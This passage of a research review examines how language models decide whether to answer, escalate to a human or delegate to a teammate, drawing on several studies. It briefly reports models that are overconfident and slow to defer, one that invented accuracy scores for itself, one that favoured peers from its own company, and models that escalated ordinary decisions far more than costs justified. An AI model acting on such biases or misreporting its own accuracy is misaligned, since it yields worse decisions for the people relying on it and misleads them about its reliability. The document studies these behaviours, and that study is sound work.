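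These models are small, and larger ones may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as the threshold t rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a policy of always abstaining. A model that responds to supplied probabilities may still adjust little on real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on Moon's test with supplied probabilities, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

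### Acting or asking a human

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied the cost of asking as well as the cost of errors. They gave eight models cases from records of human decisions and asked them to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a comment toxic, or which of two films a user would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

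In the main condition, the prompt also included an accuracy signal, such as the statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers plotted escalation against accuracy, fitted a straight line, and found the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below, calculated from this threshold, gives the ratio of error cost to labour cost at which the threshold would be optimal.

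| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the model is certain to be right, which no positive labour cost could justify. These prompts didn't state any costs, so the other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, but they show what a company would get by default. GPT-5-mini behaves as if an error costs about twice as much as a human review, and GPT-5-nano as if it costs 11 times as much. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

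To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal from the prompt. If a model escalated 40% of the time both without the signal and when the signal implied 85% accuracy, they took 85% as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). This method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, but a model might also escalate less because the prompt no longer mentions that predictions can be wrong.

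GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points on one group of comments. Even with a threshold that was right on average, it would escalate too many of those applications and too few of those comments.

### Telling the model what an error costs

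The researchers next told two models that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so the optimal rule was to act only when the answer was more than 75% likely to be correct. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows the share of decisions that matched this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
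| With error cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change helped much alone, but together they added 16.8 points. GPT-5-mini gained from each change alone, and its combined gain of 22.4 points was only slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. The models may differ partly because GPT-5-mini's baseline still includes some reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't let users switch off entirely.

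These results are better evidence of adjustment to costs than those of Wang and colleagues, but they cover only one cost ratio, 4. Both models started with thresholds well below 75%, so any warning that made them more cautious would have moved their thresholds in the right direction. To show that the models were using the ratio itself, an experiment would have to vary it and check that the threshold moved to 50% at a ratio of 2 and to 90% at a ratio of 10.

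The researchers did vary the cost ratio when they tested a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B. They had trained it on written calculations that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1. At 91% accuracy, for example, a ratio of 8 gives 0.09 × 8 = 0.72, so the model should act, while a ratio of 20 gives 1.8, so it should escalate. The trained model made the optimal choice in 98% to 100% of cases for every task and wording, including the film task, which was not in its training data. The tests used the same six cost ratios as the training, from 2 to 50, so they don't show how well the model handles new ones, although the arithmetic would be the same.

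The training taught the model to apply a threshold to a stated accuracy but not to estimate its own. Without the accuracy signal, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Such a guess is good enough when the ratio is 2 or 50, because the thresholds of 50% and 98% are far from that range. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model got only 48% to 68% of decisions right.

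Moon addressed that harder problem by training one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, using estimates of its accuracy on each question to set the targets. The trained model answered 31% of new questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered at least as many. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding a request to keep replies short raised this to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but Moon trained it only once, and the request for short replies disrupted it in the same way.

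### A human who is always right

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the recorded human decision as the correct answer, so the expected accuracy gain from deferring is always 1 − p. Their study therefore tests where a model sets its threshold for deferring, but not whether it responds to differences in human accuracy.

This definition fits the loan task if the person who receives the case is the lender whose approval counts. It fits the hotel task less well, because the correct answer there is what the guest eventually did, and a hotel manager who receives the case would also have to guess.

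Suppose the manager is right 80% of the time and an error costs four times as much as the manager's time. Shaikh's formula then lowers the threshold from 75% to 55% (0.80 − 0.25). At p = 0.60, acting has an expected cost of 0.40 × 4 = 1.6, while escalating costs 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.8. The model should act, but the fine-tuned model would escalate because its calculation leaves out the manager's mistakes and so puts the cost of escalating at 1.

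### Ranking cases and moving the threshold

Several experiments found that costs have little effect on abstention, which is compatible with the finding that confidence drives it. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining. It sees equal numbers of questions at confidence levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which match its accuracy, and it always declines only those at 0.5. When a mistake costs 1.5 points, the threshold for answering is 0.6, so the model's choices are optimal. When a mistake costs 4 points, the threshold is 0.8, so the model should also decline the questions at 0.7. If it keeps answering them, it averages 0 points per question instead of 0.17. Confidence would still perfectly predict which questions the model declines, even though the penalty has no effect.

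Kumaran and colleagues measured how confidence affects which questions a model declines, while Wang and colleagues measured how the penalty affects the number it declines. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether their models declined the questions with the lowest confidence, so their results don't contradict the causal evidence. The results do show that a strong link between confidence and abstention isn't enough for good decisions when the penalty changes.

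The studies disagree more on whether models can move their thresholds when told to. Kumaran and colleagues' models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but not by the right amount. Their prompt gave the threshold as a percentage and told the model to compare it with its own estimate, while Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, L, so the model had to work out the threshold, L/(1 + L), itself. This may explain part of the difference in results, but Moon's prompts also stated the threshold and his models barely responded. His models were much smaller than most of those Kumaran and colleagues tested, and they answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. No experiment has varied all these features on the same models.

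Confidence also only weakly predicted whether Moon's small models answered. Without the "I abstain" line, they were about six percentage points more likely to answer when their verbal confidence was above the stated threshold than when it was below. For models like these, the link between confidence and abstention is in doubt, so adjusting the threshold correctly would not be enough to make them abstain when they should.

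A designer can apply a threshold outside the model instead of relying on the model's own, as Wang and colleagues did with verbal confidence. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true and used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "true" into an estimate of accuracy. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, this system answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. At 0.5, it clearly outscored the prompt with the "I abstain" line, but at the higher thresholds the difference was small or uncertain.

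The conversion also has to suit the questions it is applied to. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by declining every question.

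## Whether the other party's accuracy enters the decision

The penalty experiments changed how much a decider lost by making an error or asking for help. In them, either nobody else would answer or the human was right by definition, so they could not show whether a decider considers the other party's accuracy. Testing that requires a fallback that makes mistakes, some evidence of how often it makes them, and a comparison between stronger and weaker fallbacks. Ackerman provides all three for language models. In other experiments, people decide and an AI is the fallback.

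### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a language model and an invented teammate try to get as many questions right as they can between them.

1. Before the game, the model answers every question alone. This baseline test records which questions it gets right and, for some models, the probability it gives each possible answer.
2. The game prompt opens with 50 other questions from the same set. It marks whether the teammate got each one right but leaves out what the teammate answered. In the published example, it also lists the model's own answers without marking them.
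3. The model then sees a new question and either answers it or delegates it. A correct answer from either party counts equally.

A model can therefore count the teammate's successes, but it may have to judge its own accuracy without being told its score.

Ackerman tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, released between February 2024 and August 2025. He used 447 science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. In the baseline test, the models averaged 48% on multiple choice and 23% on short answers, so a good teammate could have corrected many of their answers.

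Confidence had a real but modest effect. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after controlling for other variables, here visible signs of difficulty. The highest partial correlations mentioned earlier, 0.3 for baseline correctness and nearly 0.5 for answer entropy, correspond to about 9% and 25% of the variation that the controls leave unexplained.

The figure for correctness probably understates how much the models used their confidence. Token probabilities separated right from wrong baseline answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75, so even a model that followed its confidence perfectly would often have delegated questions it could answer. Still, visible signs of difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own results did.

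Ackerman also ran a version without a teammate, in which a model could pass on a question or answer it, gaining one point if right and losing one if wrong. The results were broadly similar, but passing was more closely related than delegating to the model's guess at how hard the question is for people. Having a teammate may therefore make models rely a little less on how hard a question looks.

Nearly all the models delegated more to a teammate with a better record of accuracy, and larger or more capable models were no more sensitive to that record than others.

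In the regression test, b₁ is the weight on the decider's own accuracy and b₂ is the weight on the other party's. Results from the game suggest that both are positive for many models, which is evidence against a pure confidence rule. But Ackerman reports correlations rather than these coefficients, so we can't calculate b₂/b₁ or tell whether any model gives the two accuracies equal weight, as the gain rule requires.

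### How far the models were from the best policy

In this game, a model could make the team as accurate as its better member by comparing the two overall accuracies and giving every question to the more accurate party, without using its confidence on any question. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than this on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, the team was substantially less accurate than its better member alone.

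This can happen even when a model delegates more to a more accurate teammate, if the increase is too small. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and its teammate on 80%. If the model delegates a random half, the team gets 70%, ten points less than if it had delegated everything. To beat 80% while keeping half of the questions, the model would have to be right on more than 80% of those it keeps, and therefore on fewer than 40% of the rest. Few of the confidence signals in the study separated questions that sharply.

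Ackerman's appendix has two scores for whether a model leaned towards answering or delegating. The simpler one is

FPR · t − FNR · (1 − t),

where t is the teammate's accuracy. FPR is the share of questions the model answered despite getting them wrong at baseline, and FNR is the share it delegated despite getting them right. A positive score is supposed to indicate overconfidence.

This score can penalise the best policy. If a model has a 50% chance of being right on every question and its teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer everything. But half of its answers will be wrong, so it scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and looks overconfident. If the teammate is right 80% of the time, the model should delegate everything, but then it scores −0.10 and looks underconfident. Ackerman acknowledges that the score mixes up bias with calibration.

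The second score avoids this by comparing the model's highest answer probability on each question with the teammate's accuracy. It adds up the gaps on questions the model answered when the teammate looked better, subtracts the gaps on questions the model delegated when the model looked better, and divides by the total of both. The result shows whether the model departs from the gain rule more by answering or by delegating, with token-probability confidence as the estimate of p(x). It doesn't measure the size of those departures, because a model that never delegates by mistake scores 1 whether it should have delegated one of the questions it answered or a hundred.

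Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two subjects in two formats and found a significant bias towards answering in 15 of the 16 combinations. GPT-5 had the most extreme bias. It doesn't return token probabilities, so its measured bias must come from the simpler score and may include some good decisions to answer.

The clearest evidence that some models are reluctant to defer is that they hesitated even when the teammate had a record of 50 out of 50. A reasonable estimate of that teammate's accuracy is about 98%, since a perfect record doesn't prove that it never errs, so a model should answer only when it is almost certain. Ackerman suggests that training may have instilled a general habit of answering.

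Some of the models' explanations for their choices suggested that they had trouble comparing the two accuracies. Claude Opus 4.1 put the teammate's score at 36% or 38%, close to the actual 40%, but invented widely different scores for itself. In one case it noted that it had no score of its own to compare, and it answered because the teammate's score was below 50%.

Grok 3 tended to delegate too much. It delegated a question about the video game Terraria "as a test" of the knowledge of a teammate who had got 5 of 50 questions right. It also wrote down the answer it would have given, which matched its baseline answer and had an average token probability of 0.74. That probability may overstate Grok 3's accuracy, but delegation would help only if its real chance of being right were below about 10%.

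These examples come from a few replies, and the newest model in the study dates from August 2025. Newer models generally used their confidence more than older ones did, so current models may also do better.

The game does not show whether models track what a teammate is good at. The teammate has one overall accuracy, so a model could count 20 successes in 50 and do just as well without tracking which 20 they were. In the skin clinic with four types of lesion, a model that did the same would know the dermatologist's overall accuracy but not their low accuracy on type A, which the gain rule needs.

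### Peers with different skills

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionBench*, ran 11 models on multi-step tasks, such as looking up facts or handling a customer's request. While working on a task, a model could send part of it to any of the others. The researchers had measured each model's pass rate on seven skills, including numerical computation and information retrieval, and they varied how much of this information the deciding model could see.

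The table shows how often a delegation went to the peer with the highest pass rate on the relevant skill. The last column gives the average number of delegations per task on GAIA, the set of tasks where models delegated most.

| Information about peers | Delegations counted | Sent to the best peer | Delegations per GAIA task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | 0.41 |
| Description from public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% | 0.28 |
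| Measured pass rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% | 0.31 |
| Summaries by two other models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% | 0.29 |
| Measured pass rates, only on request | 122 | 29.5% | 0.19 |

A random choice among ten peers would be the best one about 10% of the time. Models given only the peers' names did slightly better, and letting them look up pass rates doubled how often they chose the best peer. Gao and colleagues conclude that information helps more when a model requests it than when the prompt supplies it.

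The counts suggest that the improvement instead came mostly from sending less work to peers other than the best one. With names only, the models delegated about 48 times to the best peer and 291 times to others. With pass rates on request, they delegated about 36 times to the best peer and 86 times to others, so they did not find the best peer more often. Delegating less to the other peers is correct under the gain rule if those peers were no better than the model itself. But a model that had become less inclined to delegate in general would also have cut these delegations, and we can't tell from the study which happened.

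A low share also doesn't necessarily mean the choices were poor. Some pass rates came from very few attempts, such as 9 successes in 11 for Claude Opus 4.7 on following company policy. The standard error of that rate is about 12 percentage points, so the top-ranked peer may not be the best, and sending work to the second may be no worse. The counts also cover only about a third of the delegations implied by the published rates.

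Other cues influenced the choice of peer. GPT-5.5 delegated to other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, although this figure is based on 52 delegations. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than expected by chance. Better choices of peer did not improve the overall results, partly because delegation was too rare to change many outcomes. The average score on GAIA was 0.407 when models saw only peers' names and 0.408 when they could also request pass rates.

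The study shows that a peer's accuracy on a skill can affect which model receives the work. It doesn't estimate b₁ or b₂ in the regression test, because it only analyzes what happens after a model has decided to delegate. A direct test would compare how often the same model delegates on skills where its best peer is much more accurate and on skills where no peer is more accurate.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) has a simpler design with the same limit. A model receives the past success rates of two peers and chooses one to solve an arithmetic problem. It has no option to solve the problem itself, so its own accuracy doesn't enter the decision. Each peer's chance of being right is also fixed across problems.

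Designers can build skill records into a system instead of relying on a model to use them. *MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) does this with three copies of GPT-4 that have different instructions. Each copy's score for a task combines its verbal confidence with its past success rate on that kind of task. If the first copy's score falls below a threshold, normally 0.5, the system collects the others' scores and gives the task to the copy with the highest score.

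This method uses a confidence rule to decide whether to delegate, then compares accuracies to decide which copy gets the task. If the first copy scores 0.55 and another scores 0.95, the first keeps the task, although delegating would raise accuracy by 40 percentage points if the scores are accurate. If they score 0.45 and 0.52, the first delegates for a gain of seven points. Asking every copy for its score on every task would allow a full gain rule but would require more calls to the model.

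Wang and Shu report that their system got 82.4% of 700 tasks right, compared with 65.3% for a single copy of GPT-4. Without the comparison between copies, it got 78.9%. The system learned from the correct answers as it worked through the test, an advantage the single copy didn't have. These results concern a rule that the designers wrote, so they are not evidence about what a language model would do by itself.

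### People deciding whether to use an AI

Biswas and colleagues had 240 adults in the United States decide whether to defer to an AI whose accuracy varied by topic. The AI followed a script and was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task and saw the correct answer after each trial.

People delegated more on travel planning and picture questions than on grammar. But each task was always paired with the same AI accuracy, so accuracy may not be the only reason. Among people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, the odds of delegating were about 2.2 times as high for travel planning as for grammar, and 3.2 times as high for picture questions. One reason may be that planning an itinerary is more work than checking a sentence. Rotating the three accuracies among the tasks would have separated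 the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task.

Impressions of the AI also carried over from one task to the next. People who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. Some of this could reflect general optimism about AI, which would raise both numbers. Because the order of the tasks was random, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task gives a cleaner comparison. People who had just done the task where the AI was right 90% of the time started the next one with a belief about 5 points higher than people who had just done the task where it was right 30% of the time. So people treated the AI's accuracy as mostly, but not entirely, specific to each task.

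In the regression described earlier, the coefficients were −1.54 for self-confidence and 1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy, close to the equal weights that the gain rule requires. If both ratings rise by 10 points, the believed gain stays the same and the odds of delegating rise by only 4%.

The ratio b₂/b₁ is 1.25, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.3 if the two estimates are independent. This interval is wide enough that people might weight the AI's accuracy twice as heavily as their own.

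The paper's introduction says that self-confidence did not predict delegation once belief was in the regression, but the results show the opposite. The coefficient for confidence was −1.12 without belief and −1.54 with it. We would expect the coefficient to grow in magnitude if people who felt able to do a task also tended to rate the AI highly on it, because the two influences would partly cancel until the regression separated them. Easy tasks could produce this pattern by making people more confident in both themselves and the AI.

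The test covers only believed accuracy gain, and only at the level of tasks. The AI made its mistakes on random trials within each task, so nobody could have learned which individual questions to hand over.

### The AI confidence at which a person should switch

An AI that reports its confidence on each question gives the decider evidence about q(x). Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how a person should use this evidence. The person is now the decider, so p is the person's chance of being right and q is the AI's.

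Suppose the AI's accuracy rises with its confidence, from below the person's accuracy to above it. The switch point, c*, is the AI confidence at which the two are equally likely to be right. The person should keep their own answer when the AI's confidence is below c* and take the AI's answer when it is at or above c*. This is the gain rule with no fee, since the person uses the AI's answer exactly when q is at least p.

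The switch point is not simply the AI confidence that equals the person's own, because the AI may be overconfident or underconfident. Li and Steyvers assume that the AI's confidence, converted to log-odds, follows a bell curve with mean μ₁ when the AI is right and a lower mean μ₀ when it is wrong. Both curves have the same standard deviation, σ. If θ is the AI's overall accuracy, and logit(z) is the log-odds ln(z/(1 − z)), then

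logit(c*) = σ² · [logit(p) − logit(θ)] / (μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₀ + μ₁)/2.

Whether a person should switch to an AI's answer depends on the AI's overall accuracy as well as its confidence on the question. For example, if an AI is right 66% of the time, with μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 1 and σ = 1 (which gives its confidence an AUROC of 0.76), a person with a 55% chance of being right should switch when the AI's confidence reaches 51%, and a person with an 80% chance should switch when it reaches 77%. If the AI were right only 55% of the time overall, the first person's switch point would rise from 51% to 62%.

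To test the theory, Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which colour was most common. After answering and rating their confidence, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the correct one. Each person did 100 trials with one of five AIs.

The last column below gives the formula's switch point for someone whose chance of being right on every trial equals the group's average accuracy without the AI.

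| AI accuracy | AUROC of AI's confidence | People alone | People with AI | Switch-point policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's accuracy rose from 67% to 78% across the four groups, although the more accurate groups were no better at the task alone. Since Li and Steyvers assigned people to the AIs at random, this is strong evidence that people used the AI's confidence on individual questions.

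The results with the last AI show how much such information can help. This AI was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, so a person who compared only overall accuracy would have ignored it and stayed at 57% accuracy. With its advice, people reached 78%. They also did better than the groups whose AI was right 66% of the time but had less informative confidence.

People came close to the switch-point policy, but someone whose own confidence distinguishes easy trials from hard ones could beat it by using a different switch point on each trial. The groups had 21 to 23 people each, so the two-point shortfalls in the second and third rows could easily be chance.

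The task also differs from deferral in that people saw the AI's answer before deciding, and had nothing to decide when it matched their own. A clinic has to choose whether to defer a photograph to a dermatologist before it knows what the dermatologist will say.

Li and Steyvers's published analysis can't be used to estimate b₁ and b₂ because it predicts whether the final answer was right, not whether the person followed the AI. However, the experiment recorded the data needed for a regression that predicts whether the person followed the AI: each person's initial confidence, the AI's confidence and the final answer on every trial. On trials where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's, the regression could use the person's confidence as p and the chance that the AI was right at its stated confidence as q.

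A similar experiment with a language model would add a teammate's confidence, but not the teammate's answer, to each question in the Delegate Game. The same question could then appear once with a confident teammate and once with a doubtful one. If confidence predicted the teammate's accuracy, a model that follows the gain rule would delegate more often when the teammate was confident, even if the teammate's overall record was the same.
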